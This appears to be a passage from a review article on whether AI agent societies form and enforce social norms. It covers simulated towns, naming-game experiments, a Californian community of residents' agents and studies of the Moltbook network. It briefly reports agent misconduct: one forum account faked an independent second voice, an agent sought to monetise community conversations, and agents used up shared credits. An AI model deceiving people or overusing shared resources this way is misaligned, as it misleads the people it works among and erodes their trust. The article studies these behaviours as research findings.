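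Crime in the mixed town rose quickly and then levelled off. Akkil and colleagues suggest that the agents may have developed some restraint, but crime could also have levelled off because the two main offenders were expelled. The vote to expel them avoided the second-order free-rider problem, since the software removed them and no agent had to take on the burden of punishing them.

### What one run can show

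The published figures come from one run per town. Akkil and colleagues ran each version several times and say the broad outcomes were consistent, but they draw no statistical conclusions about the models. They also used cheaper models rather than each developer's best.

One run shows that an outcome is possible, but not how often it happens or what caused it. If a town collapsed in half of all runs, three runs would all end in collapse one time in eight. Bin Tareaf traced a single naming-game run in which 6 committed agents out of 24 overturned a convention after 162 interactions. That run matches the 25 per cent threshold found with people, but in other runs two models switched when 20 per cent of agents were committed, five needed 30 per cent or more, and two never switched at any share tested.

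Anagnou and Salge's third test also requires repeated runs. If every Claude town becomes peaceful and every Grok town collapses, the model largely determines the outcome, and the towns' order looks less like a norm. However, broad labels such as "stable" could cover peaceful towns with quite different constitutions, so comparing the constitutions would be a better test.

### Residents' agents in California

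The Californian community had 239 personal agents, each working for a resident. In their advance plan, the organisers expected more than 500 people to spend time there over the month, with about 150 present at once (Edge Esmeralda, 2026). One resident built a public forum where agents wrote 469 posts and worked on a "living constitution".

Cosmos Institute doesn't say how many of the 239 agents helped draft the constitution, and it describes no penalties for breaking it. A written charter becomes a norm only when members react to those who ignore it. The agents did have some disagreement about proper conduct on the forum. Huxiu describes an agent called PoolParty that wanted to package the discussions and earn money from them. Other agents objected that this would turn the community's conversations into a product, and the argument went on for several rounds.

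In another incident on the forum, one account wrote both sets of replies in what appeared to be a discussion of a proposal between two agents. Readers who took the second reply as independent support would have been misled, and a reputation system would have counted one participant twice.

The agents also faced a social dilemma, in which each used shared computing credits to serve its own resident and together they used them up. In a separate project, AI representatives of residents allocated $10,000 to proposals such as a sauna and filament for 3D printers. Each judged the proposals independently, and an algorithm combined their judgements. Residents didn't confirm the result before the system recorded it. People designed this institution, and they shaped the rest of the experiment too. For example, about twenty residents wrote instructions for how their agents should negotiate.

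### A social network for agents

Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, operated on a much larger scale, and several research groups studied it in early 2026. Some found signs that agents enforced norms. *OpenClaw Agents on Moltbook* (2026) found that posts containing risky instructions were more likely than others to draw replies that upheld a norm. *MoltNet* (2026) found that most communities had recognisable styles of posting. Posts about a token-trading scheme then spread into many of these communities, and of the 30 that discussed the scheme, 21 had at least one complaint.

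But half of the 60 communities that discussed the scheme without being invaded also complained about it. Many agents may therefore have been objecting to the scheme wherever they came across it, rather than defending their own community's customs. Social maintenance also requires offenders to change their behaviour afterwards, and neither study shows that they did.

*Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* (2026) found that Moltbook's agents interacted heavily but didn't adapt to one another, converge or gain lasting influence. *Structural Divergence Between AI-Agent and Human Social Networks in Moltbook* (2026) reports that the top 10 per cent of agents received nearly half of all interactions, and that two-way exchanges were rarer than chance would predict. Agents have few opportunities for direct reciprocity in such a network, because an agent that never hears back from a partner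 can't reward or punish it.

These findings may not describe autonomous agents. *The Anatomy of the Moltbook Social Graph* (2026) found that conversations in the site's first three and a half days were shallow and formulaic, but it couldn't rule out that people or simple bots had written some of the posts.

### Is learning from human text enough?

*A Theory of Appropriateness That Accounts for Norms of Rationality* (2026) gives a reason to expect human-like norms from AI agents. In its account, an agent acts by completing a pattern, given its memory and present situation, so it can follow a convention without calculating payoffs. If an agent's memory is full of others driving on the left, it is unlikely to drive on the right. Each agent that keeps left adds another precedent, and changing the precedents would change the behaviour.

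Several experiments fit this account. De Marzo's agents joined a visible majority without any reward, and most of the models in Chen's experiments copied what their group had done before, even when the group had favoured outsiders. Human text also contains many examples of people scolding, gossiping and forgiving, so models have patterns for enforcing norms as well as following them.

Anagnou and Salge accept that models inherit these tendencies but doubt that they work the same way. Parents, friends and colleagues react to a person's conduct throughout life. A model learns from records of such reactions rather than by experiencing them, and after training there may be nothing to correct a tendency that doesn't suit its circumstances.

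Agents that copy others may also fail to identify which behaviour matters. *Reading the Room* (2026) placed a language-model newcomer in a debating community that shared its reasoning only with members who followed an arbitrary norm. Newcomers could learn this norm only with an explicit framework for reasoning about norms. They also copied unnecessary habits, even when the experimenters penalised them for it. Agents like this could preserve a community's customs, including useless ones, and be hard to correct through sanctions.

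Experiments could settle part of the disagreement. Anagnou and Salge suggest comparing models before and after fine-tuning to find which stage of training a tendency comes from. They also suggest using the logs of a working multi-agent system to recreate it at a chosen moment, then running it again with the agents' rewards and punishments removed. If imitation alone sustains a pattern of behaviour, the pattern should persist without them.
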